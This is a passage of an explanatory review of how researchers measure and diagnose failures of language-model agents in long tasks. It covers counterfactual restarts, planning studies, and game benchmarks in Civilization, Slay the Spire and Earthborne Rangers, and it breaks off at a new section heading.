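A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −10 to 50 points, so B could still be the better choice. With 200 continuations per choice and the same win rates, the interval narrows to between 10 and 30 points. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses restarts to train coding agents, warns that a single pair of continuations does not establish what an action caused.

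A model that failed a run might succeed on a second attempt even without a correction, so comparing a corrected run with the original failure can exaggerate the correction's value. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore runs five continuations with the corrected action and five with the agent's original action. If the original action leads to success three times and the correction four times, the correction has added little.

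Both sets of continuations must start from the same situation, including the state of the game or program, what the model can see of the earlier run, and the number of steps left. Some relevant details can be easy to overlook. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from exact copies, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it made all 24 match.

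The mismatch never changed the final result in this test. An examiner who wants the average result over good and bad luck also doesn't need to reproduce the original luck, as long as chance works the same way after both choices. But few studies of agent failure restart runs. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on why agents fail, one model classified only one paper as restoring a working state and continuing the same agent, and the other classified three that way.

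The result also depends on which model continues the run, as it did in the planting game. A restart therefore measures the value of a choice for one model with a given number of steps left. A stronger model might recover easily from the same position.

### What readers of a transcript miss

Researchers can use restarts to check whether a judge who reads the record of a failed run finds the step that mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, with a coding agent that used the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The agent attempted each of 150 software repairs eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28, so an early choice could make little difference on those tasks. The researchers chose 47 failed runs from tasks with between two and six successes and restarted the agent from many points in each, using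 an average of 331 continuations per run. Where that many continuations are impractical, as in the strategy game Civilization, researchers can instead estimate the chance of victory from the current state.

Four language models then read the failed runs and named the first mistake in each. Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after 95 of the named steps. It did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four. Some measurements used as few as 16 continuations before and after a step, so they could easily have missed small drops. But two of the four models also reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of those ten runs, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels.

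The measurements were more useful than the labels for deciding when to abandon a run. The researchers calculated that abandoning a run at the point the measurements indicated, and starting over with the remaining steps, raised the success rate from 44% to 57%, while doing so at the point a judge labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for agents that search for documents. It removed one of the ten documents returned by a search and replayed the run from that point. How useful a document looked on its own did not predict how much removing it changed the run.

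### The first questions in a game of 100

In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used restarts to measure how much the opening determines the outcome of a long game. The game is a version of Twenty Questions in which a model sees the problem a machine-learning paper addresses and has to discover the paper's solution by asking 100 yes-or-no questions. In one paper, the problem is how to get a program that designs molecules to produce large rings when there are few examples to learn from. The solution is to guide the program with a mathematical description of the holes in a shape.

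Another model, which has the full paper, answers yes, no or unknown. After every ten questions, the player writes down its best guess, and three models score from 1 to 10 how much of the idea the player has recovered. The test uses 200 papers that appeared after the players' training data ended.

All six models made most of their progress in the first ten questions, gaining 1.3 to 3.2 points. Over the next 20 they gained only 0.2 to 0.8. Three models then stalled, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily. Scores after ten questions correlated with final scores at 0.76 to 0.87. That alone doesn't show the early questions mattered, because an easy paper would produce high scores both early and late.

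The restarts remove this problem. Each model played three games on every paper. Gao and colleagues took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the three, cut both off after *k* questions, and had the same model continue each one to question 100 three more times. Each comparison involves one paper and one model, so neither the paper's difficulty nor the model's general skill can explain a difference.

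| Model | *k* | Gap at question *k* | Gap at question 100 | Better start still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 10 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 63% |
| | 20 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 70% |
| | 30 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 64% |
| | 20 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 69% |
| | 30 | 1.86 | 1.70 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 68% |
| | 20 | 2.32 | 2.45 | 78% |
| | 30 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 77% |
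| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 | 1.48 | 1.37 | 66% |
| | 20 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 71% |
| | 30 | 2.14 | 2.20 | 79% |

The table is good evidence that early choices affect the final result. The better start finished ahead on at least 63% of the papers in every comparison. If the first ten questions had no lasting influence, that share would be about half, and with 200 papers chance would typically move it by only 3 or 4 points.

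A better start gives a lasting lead, but there is little sign that early mistakes compound. The gap between the stronger and weaker starts grew in six of the twelve comparisons and shrank in the other six, mostly by small amounts. The largest change was for Gemma after ten questions, where runs from the weaker start closed about a quarter of the gap.

Runs may also recover from a worse start. In the table, the better start after ten questions failed to stay ahead on 32% to 37% of papers, and after 30 questions on 21% to 27%. We can't treat all of these as recoveries, because with only three continuations from each start, the results depend a good deal on luck, and the table has no margins of error.

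The gaps are larger than those between typical openings because the researchers compared the best of three games with the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of three differ by about one and a half times as much as two games picked at random. Each gap also reflects at least ten questions and their answers, so it doesn't measure the value of any single question.

The choice of models also matters, because a model that gains almost nothing from any position will preserve whatever gap it starts with, and three of the four models in this test were the ones that stalled after question 30. GPT-5.4, the model most likely to recover, was not included. Having it continue the other models' poor openings could show whether those positions were bad in themselves or only bad for the models that had reached them.

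Other results from the same study suggest that the weaker models were held back partly by how they chose their questions. After learning that one paper's method used statistics of a network's weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic, without asking whether the main idea lay elsewhere. GPT-OSS-120B's score after 30 questions rose from 4.16 to 5.20 when it could choose each question from proposals by four models, so it could apparently recognise a good question more easily than it could think of one.

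### Wrong turns in a network of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. To find the capital of the country where a film's director was born, a program can follow links from the film to the director, then to the birthplace, the country and the capital. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used three sets of such questions to study early wrong choices. They gave the model a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing facts could not cause a failure. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

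The researchers changed how links were chosen but kept the same model and link scoring. Step-by-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far. Lookahead tries each available link, simulates the route for two steps and compares the totals. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a language model compare whole routes. FLARE then takes one step and plans again.

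They defined a trap as a first link that scores well immediately but makes the answer unreachable, or much further away than another link would. A run's first error is the step where it leaves every optimal route. Recovery is the share of runs that still reach the correct answer after their first error.

| Measure | Step-by-step choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
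| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than step-by-step choice, because it ranks routes by the same immediate scores. Keeping several routes open gave it a somewhat better chance of recovering. Lookahead avoided most traps and recovered about four times as often as step-by-step choice, but more than three quarters of its first errors still led to failure.

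The recovery rates don't compare the methods from the same positions, because each method made its own errors. Lookahead may have recovered more often partly because its errors were milder. Wang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by forcing the first step. All the methods they compared performed equally well after a correct first link, and all failed after a trap. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between methods on these questions. Some of the failures after a trap were inevitable, because some traps by definition put the answer out of reach.

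The rates in the table also can't cover every question. On one question set, WebQSP, step-by-step choice took a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of first errors. Those rates would limit its accuracy to about 51%, but its accuracy in the main results is 73.8%. The table's rates probably come only from questions for which the researchers could construct a trap.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a rule that always picks the option with the highest immediate score, but a model that writes out the consequences of several options before choosing doesn't have to follow such a rule. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, while a model trained by trial and error to reason before acting, with no separate search program, succeeded on 77.4%.

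Wang and colleagues prove that lookahead can miss every reward just beyond the last step it simulates. In the planting game, suppose a player always compares totals over the next three rounds and harvests when they tie. The player plants once, sees no further gain from planting, and finishes with 36 points, compared with 20 for harvesting every time and a possible 60. Lookahead also requires a way to try out moves without making them. A program can do this in a graph of known facts, but the manager of a real company cannot do it.

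### Looking ahead without using it

Many newer models write out possible futures before they act. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this affects the models' choices. They had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, in which players take turns to place pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns. The full written reasoning was available for fourteen of the models, all from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 converted 9,696 of these reasoning texts into search trees, which list the moves a model considered, the replies it expected and its answers to those replies.

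The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula carried the value of the deepest positions back to the first move, as a chess program does. Another scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the first alone was right on 512. Models that considered more candidate moves tended to win more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves.

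They also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move itself, the decision changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. Putting back the paragraphs about the opponent's replies as well lowered this only slightly, to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

This test could miss the effect of deeper analysis, because a paragraph describing a move as strong may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper analysis but leaving that conclusion would then change little, even if the analysis had mattered. The prediction results don't depend on these edits, but they do depend on how the formulas value a position. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general way of valuing positions, the formula that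 excluded deeper moves still did better for every model, though three models seemed to give deeper moves some weight. The study covers one game, and strong models whose reasoning is published only in summary may behave differently.

### Observation, belief and action

A model may also choose badly because it misreads the situation, or because it understands the situation but fails to use what it knows. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated these causes in three games with hidden information: a repeated two-action game, simplified poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

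To measure what a model had inferred, the researchers trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict a hidden fact from the language model's internal activity. In the repeated game, for instance, a probe estimated how often the opponent would choose each action. They call a probe's estimate the model's internal belief. In four of five comparisons, it was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked directly. But the beliefs responded less well to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10 of the repeated game, the correlation between the changes in belief and those probability theory requires had fallen to less than half its initial value.

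Acting on the beliefs was a larger problem. In about 95% of repeated games, the best action according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, partly because it preferred the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Telling a model its own internal belief in words reduced this bias but did not consistently raise its payoffs.

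A probe can detect information that the model may not be able to use, and the researchers trained these probes with the correct answers. In the main tests, the models also had to choose an action without written reasoning, which probably made it harder for them to apply what they had worked out. Newer models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

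Unlike in a long strategy game, the model's choice in one round of the repeated game also does not change its options or the opponent's behaviour in the next, because the opponent follows a fixed strategy. The models therefore lost points on decisions with no delayed consequences, and a fixed question set could have revealed the same weakness.

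## Civilization and Slay the Spire as long tests of strategy

In the strategy game Civilization, a city founded early produces research for the rest of the game, and in the card game Slay the Spire, a card taken after the first fight can turn up in every later fight. Models in the 2026 tests often failed to check on their rivals or to carry out their own plans. The best models now nearly always win Slay the Spire at its easiest setting but rarely at its hardest. Identifying the choices that lost a game is much harder than counting wins.

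Civilization is a series of games in which each player leads a people from ancient times into the space age, founding cities, developing technology, and trading or fighting with rivals. Two separate tests are called *CivBench*. One, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), uses Civilization V, and the other, by Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), uses Civilization VI.

### Estimating the chance of victory in Civilization V

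Chen and colleagues ran 307 games of Civilization, each with eight players competing to win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, played alongside players run entirely by the game's built-in AI. Each turn, a model received a written report and could choose technologies, policies and a type of victory to pursue. It could also set 34 weights for goals such as expansion or gold. The built-in AI then moved the units and managed the cities. In a second set-up, a weaker model first summarised parts of the report.

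Wins and losses are a poor measure of skill in these games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 28 games in each set-up. Only one of the eight players can win each game, so an average player would expect to win 3.5 of the 28, but could easily win 2 or 5 by luck. A player twice as likely to win would expect 7 wins but could easily get 5 too. The models cost about $34 a game, so playing enough games to make the difference clear would be expensive. The result also doesn't show whether a losing player trailed throughout or led for most of the game.

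The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sports analytics, which estimates each team's chance of winning while a match is still in progress. They trained seven statistical models, or estimators, on 551 games: the 307 with language models, 194 in which the built-in AI played itself, and 50 with players that picked technologies and policies at random. Most of the estimators learned which positions tended to lead to victory from 23 measures of a player's position on a given turn, such as cities, technologies and military strength, compared with those of the other players.

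Chen and colleagues checked the estimators in three ways, starting with a test on games not used to train them. In random pairs of one estimate for an eventual winner and one for an eventual loser, the best estimator gave the winner the higher number 86.5% of the time. The game's own score did so 82.5% of the time, but it predicted victories other than conquest poorly.

The researchers also checked whether the estimators relied on sensible information. In a simple version, falling behind in technology lowered a player's estimated chances most. The chosen estimator made little use of measures of war, even in games won by conquest. The researchers suggest that the game's score already reflects military success, and that data from a single turn can't show how a campaign is developing.

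The seven estimators' player rankings had an average correlation of 0.925, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of estimator. But all seven were trained on the same games and could share biases.

To score a whole game, the researchers average a player's estimated chances, giving later turns more weight:

average standing = sum of (progress × estimated chance) / sum of progress

Progress runs from 0 at the start of the game to 1 at the end. Suppose a player's chance of winning is 10% when progress is 0.2, 20% at 0.5 and 60% at 1. The average weighted by progress is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 1.7, or about 42%, compared with a plain average of 30%. The researchers then compare each player with the strongest in the same game, adjust for the civilization it played, and calculate ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which Arena uses for votes.

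No language model clearly beat the built-in AI, whose strategy volunteers have refined for more than a decade. The built-in AI's rating was set at 1500, and the best models scored 1503 (Kimi K2.5), 1497 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 1496 (Qwen 3.5) and 1491 (MiniMax-M2.5), all too close to 1500 to count as different. The random player scored 1339, which means the built-in AI would finish ahead of it only about 72% of the time. The gap is probably this small because the same program moved the units for both.

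These ratings need fewer games than a count of wins would, but they still need many. Claude's rating settled within about 20 games. In the set-up without summaries, Qwen's rating was near 1550 after a few strong games, then fell to about 1425 after 50 to 60 games.

The estimates' error fell steadily as games went on, so on average the outcome became clear gradually, though individual games may still have turned suddenly at different times. In 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), the winner was not the player with the strongest position over the whole game. For example, a player can trail for a long time and then win with a surprise science victory.

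Most models changed the type of victory they pursued two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already well below the 12.5% an average player would have. They may have stuck with failing plans for too long, but players in trouble also have more reason to change course, so the timing alone doesn't show that switching earlier would have helped.

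### An unnoticed threat in Civilization VI

Before turning to Civilization, Wilkinson wrote a fixed test of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British government. GPT-5 scored 99.26%. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) concluded that the test measured recall and could not show whether a model could stick to a plan and adapt it over hundreds of decisions.

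In one game of Civilization VI, an AI agent built the map's dominant trade network, made alliances on every border and came close to a diplomatic victory. Meanwhile, French culture spread through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it, and each countermeasure failed. On turn 305, the agent destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, but not by the culture victory the agent had been trying to prevent.

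The agent's late choices were poor partly because it had not acted earlier. An examiner who saw only turn 305 might blame the decision to use nuclear weapons, although more useful decisions had been available many turns earlier. But we can't tell from one game how late a peaceful response would still have worked. Stopping France's cultural growth might not have saved the agent either, given how France eventually won.

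Wilkinson attributes such failures to the "sensorium effect". A human player sees the map, notifications and moving units without asking. The agent receives information only when it calls one of 76 tools, so it can miss anything it doesn't think to check. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent concentrated on science, even though it had standing instructions to use its tools for tracking religion.

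Andrews and colleagues looked for the same problem in 23 full games, played in April 2026 by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The agents were given written guidance to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of the games. In all 20, a check would have revealed the rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent didn't check during that time. In the other 12, it checked at least once, so checking more often might not have prevented the loss.

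The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. The researchers took 142 specific commitments from the agents' notes, such as "Found second city". The agents carried out 57.7% of them within ten turns, with partly completed commitments counted as half. After 20 turns, they had done nothing about 27.5% of them. Some of these may have been sensible changes of plan, since the measure doesn't account for whether a commitment was still a good idea.

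All the evidence for these habits comes from a small number of games, too few to rank the models. Claude won two of eight games, Gemini one of six and GPT-5.4 none of eight, and Kimi lost its only game. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The agents lost all four games that allowed only military victory.

Scores stayed close until about turn 50 and then spread apart, and the runs that fell far behind did not catch up. Early choices may have caused this, because science leads to technologies that speed up further research. But an agent that plays badly throughout would also fall steadily behind. Andrews and colleagues compared 13 measures across 19 games, and the share of the map explored by turn 100 differed most consistently between models. Final scores varied about as much between games by the same model as between models. A model may therefore have a recognisable early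 habit whose effect on the final score is hard to detect among later events.

### Why early cards matter in Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a single-player game in which the player climbs a tower, choosing a route and fighting enemies with a deck of cards. The player also adds cards to the deck, buys items and tries to preserve health, which carries over from one fight to the next.

Early cards have lasting effects partly because they make later cards come up less often. If the player draws five cards a turn, each card comes up once every two turns in a 10-card deck and once every five turns in a 25-card deck. A card that helps the player survive the first few fights may therefore keep them from drawing better cards near the top of the tower. But a player who refuses every such card may not get that far. As in the planting game, a choice that looks worse now may be better for the whole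 run, but here the result also depends on which cards and enemies appear by chance.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. A model must operate the game through its screen and play for long stretches without help. Epoch AI tests models at the base difficulty and at the hardest. The harder levels change things like shop prices, the damage strong enemies do and the number of bosses the player must fight, according to the games site TheGamer.

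Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Even with 100 runs each, the gap of three percentage points between Sol and Astra could easily be due to chance.

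The base difficulty therefore can't measure much further improvement, but the hardest one can. A player at the hardest level has less room to recover from a bad card or a careless fight, so the same mistakes may lose more runs. The win rates alone don't show whether models also make more mistakes there.

Players have written about Slay the Spire for nearly a decade, so the models may have learned good strategies from their training data. To check how much this mattered, Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the higher win rate doesn't mean Astra is better at the new game. Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel, so Astra trailed them by 68 percentage points in the older game and 60 in the newer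 one. Prior knowledge of the original therefore doesn't seem to explain most of Astra's success.

### Testing which memories help

An agent in a long game can't easily keep every past event in its prompt. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, used Slay the Spire 2 to test which kinds of stored information help. Their agent builds a new prompt for each decision and does not include a full record of earlier ones. The prompt has five parts that the researchers can control separately:

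- fixed instructions
- a description of the current type of situation and the legal actions
- relevant rules of the game
- summaries of past runs
- strategic guides that appear when they fit the situation

The median run lasted about 80 minutes, and the main model made a median of 67 strategic decisions per run. Simple rules or a faster model handled roughly 500 others, such as choosing a target in a fight. In the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games in each of five conditions, always with the same character and at the easiest difficulty. A win scored 100 points. A loss scored one point for each floor reached, plus about 17 points for each boss beaten.

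| What the agent used | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full instructions | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full instructions and hand-written guides | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full instructions and guides made from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full instructions, hand-written guides and summaries of past runs | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The guides may help, but the test is too small to show that they do. If they had no effect, a difference as large as three wins versus six, or larger, would still occur about 37% of the time. The researchers would need about 40 games in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a real rise in the win rate from 30% to 60%. Summaries of past runs added no wins, but a modest benefit could easily go undetected in ten games.

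The guides also affected models differently. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro guides and summaries derived from Gemini's games. Qwen's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Both models lost all five of their games with this material and all five without it.

Two publicly available agents that carried forward a growing record of the game also lost all five of their games when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longest prompt reached about 500,000 tokens, while the main part of Cheng and colleagues' prompts was typically 5,000. But these agents differed from Cheng and colleagues' agent in other ways too, and one often tried invalid actions. A fair test of the longer record would change only the memory.

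The win counts don't show whether a guide helped by improving the deck, the route or the play within fights. The researchers released records of 298 completed runs, which others can search for decisions that the guides changed.

### How much better a specialised program plays

A program made for one game gives some idea of how much a general model could improve. *Amber Eye*, by a developer who uses the name 8e9f, describes a program that won 90 of 100 games of the original Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty, including an extra final boss. It always played the Ironclad character. It began with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. Before each move it could examine up to 262,000 positions, and a game took 30 to 60 minutes.

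8e9f's result limits how much of the models' losses bad luck can explain. The program had no advance information about which cards it would be dealt, yet it won nine games in ten. Given the sample size, its long-run win rate is probably between 83% and 94%. So at least with this character, good enough decisions can win most runs, while the best general model won one in five at the hardest setting.

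The comparison doesn't show which decisions the general models got wrong. Some of the gap may come from choosing worse cards, some from playing them badly in fights and some from trouble with the game's controls. The models in SpireClimb had to play through the screen, whereas Amber Eye can try out moves in its own copy of the game before making them.

Specialised training doesn't guarantee strong play either. The program in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) won about 8% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, averaged across all five characters. An older program, Spire Mentor, reportedly won 14%. Both won less often than GPT-6 Astra, which won 35%, though the test conditions differed. *AlphaDefect* (2026) presents a much stronger program, with a win rate of about 80% at the hardest setting according to Kaneko (2026) in *『Slay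 the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*.

### From a whole game to a single choice

Asking a model about a single position would not reveal several of the faults found in these games. A question about how to respond to France's growing culture would have to mention that culture, and noticing it was the hard part. Such a question also would not show whether a model carries out its plans, or how well it plays with a deck that its own earlier choices have weakened.

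The games are much less useful for judging any particular choice. A Civilization VI game can involve thousands of tool calls but has only one winner. Chen and colleagues' estimates for each turn can show roughly when a player's chances fell, but the actions of seven rivals may have caused the fall. The estimates also describe how other players usually fared from similar positions, so they don't show how this model would have continued.

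Restarted runs could isolate the effect of one choice, and Chen and colleagues suggest replaying saved games in future work, but the cost is a serious obstacle. According to Andrews and colleagues, a full game of Civilization VI costs about $31 to $229 and takes two to eight hours. If a continuation from the middle of a game costs half as much, running 20 after each of two choices would cost roughly $600 to $4,600, and that would still be too few to settle most comparisons.

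A strong program may help examiners judge choices in Slay the Spire with less work. Amber Eye's training method teaches a program to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, so an examiner could compare the estimates after two different card choices. Those estimates would apply to runs that Amber Eye finishes, though, and a general model may not use the same card as well.

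## Earthborne Rangers and what a game score depends on

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, which also runs the Slay the Spire tests, measures whether models get better at an unfamiliar board game with practice. They did not when it launched in July 2026, but within months the newest models improved substantially. Over the same period, Epoch AI changed the scoring rule, the models' memory settings and the game itself. Changing one memory setting could move a model's score by more than two of the 21 available points, so a different score does not necessarily mean that the ability to learn has changed.

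### Ten attempts at the same five days

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it involves so little spatial reasoning that poor vision shouldn't hold them back. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play those five days.

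In that time a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include finishing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain notable events. The model has to discover what the objectives are. A run is ten playthroughs of the same five days, and the score is the better result from the last two. The model has this information from the start, so it can use the first eight playthroughs to experiment.

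Ten playthroughs produce more text than fits in a model's prompt. When the text reaches a set length, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Models can take notes, which are their only way to keep specific details after compaction. They can also look up the cards, the map and the rules at any time.

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the launch report, describes this as the highest-stakes decision of the playthrough, because the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The deck also represents the player's health and remaining time. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The report's figures fit a simple formula in which the player uses up one card a round in addition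 to those lost to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + cards lost to fatigue per round)

An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets 24 / 1.6 = 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got about 7.7 rounds, closer to the 5.3 rounds from random play.

A poor deck handicaps the player for all five days, much as a poor first budget handicaps the battery company. But the model can choose a new deck at the start of the next playthrough, so the benchmark can test whether it learns from the consequences of its earlier choice.

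### From flat scores to learning

For the launch report, Epoch AI had models play 10 or 30 times in a row and found very little evidence of learning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than their predecessors, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from higher scores. The models also experimented little with their decks. There were 32 broad types, but each model used the same type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the only obstacle. But a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

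A final score reflects both what a model learned and how well it played before any practice. To separate the two, Epoch AI has since late July also given models short runs of only two playthroughs, both of which count. It subtracts the short-run score from the full-run score. A model that scores 12 in both has learned nothing, while one that rises from 7 in the short run to 11 in the full run has gained four objectives, although it ranks lower on the leaderboard.

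At the end of July, these gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not on that list, perhaps because its large gain depended on the setting.

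The public leaderboard doesn't show these gains. Since September, Epoch AI has analysed its learning experiments internally and published only charts of final scores, including one that plots them against its index of general capability.

### Comparing models with 13 people

The launch report compared the models with one experienced player, who had recently achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. In July and August, Epoch AI ran a larger study with 15 people from its benchmark team's personal and professional networks, whose experience with games varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% if they scored at least 10 and 50% if they scored at least 15. Their text interface was built on the same game engine as the models' and gave them the same information as far as possible. Because ten playthroughs take a long time, they could stop early if they declared beforehand which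 two would count.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have scored above the median human on average, and have occasionally matched the best human. But the human sample is only 13 people, and Epoch AI left out two others who dropped out early. If those two quit because they were struggling, the results overstate how well people play the game.

The comparison of learning is even rougher. A person can't learn the game afresh, so Epoch AI compares each participant's best score in the first two playthroughs with their best in the last two. Participants knew that the first two didn't count, whereas models in short runs had to score highly at once. This difference may exaggerate how much people learned, although Epoch AI found nobody who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways. If Ou's comparison with humans uses these measures, the newest models may be even closer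 to human learning than the comparison suggests.

### A card that bypassed the strategy

GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply because it found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and slow travel. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts this way. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was. In September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and the reference material because it wanted to measure learning more broadly, not just whether a model could find "one weird trick".

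Astra had broken no rules, and the best human participant had used the same card. Finding a powerful strategy through practice is also close to what the benchmark was designed to measure. But once a model relies on the card, its score is a poor measure of how well it manages fatigue or plans a route, and frequent perfect scores make further progress hard to measure. Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models with and without the card, but only results without it will count toward the leaderboard.

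The ban makes older results harder to compare. Epoch AI reran several leading models without the card and found no significant change, as we would expect if none of them had fully exploited it. But the people in the human study played before the ban, so the leaderboard now compares models that can't use the card with people who could.

### Scoring rules and summaries

Until 27 July, a model's score was its average over the last fifth of its playthroughs. Epoch AI then switched to the better of the last two, to match the human study. The new rule favours models whose results vary more. A model that achieves 6 and then 12 objectives scores 9 under the old rule and 12 under the new one, while a model that achieves 9 twice scores 9 under both.

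Epoch AI warns against comparing scores from before and after this change. It also revised the prompt, first to mention that a human expert had achieved 20 objectives, and later to make clearer that the model had to discover the objectives itself. It gives no estimate of how much either revision changed the scores.

It did measure the effect of changing when compaction begins. Five models played with compaction starting at 250,000 tokens, and again with it starting at about 90% of the longest text each model could accept, usually 880,000 to 950,000 tokens.

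| Model | Change in score with the lower limit | Equivalent in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Lowering the limit changed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by about 25 percentage points, or five objectives. That is as large as Opus 5.5's learning gain in October.

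A single limit for every model therefore favours some models over others. For several weeks, Epoch AI reported the better of each model's two results. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but the higher of two noisy results tends to overstate a model's true average. New models now play with the lower limit, except for the Claude Fable series, the only models that clearly benefited from the higher one.

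### What the auditors criticised

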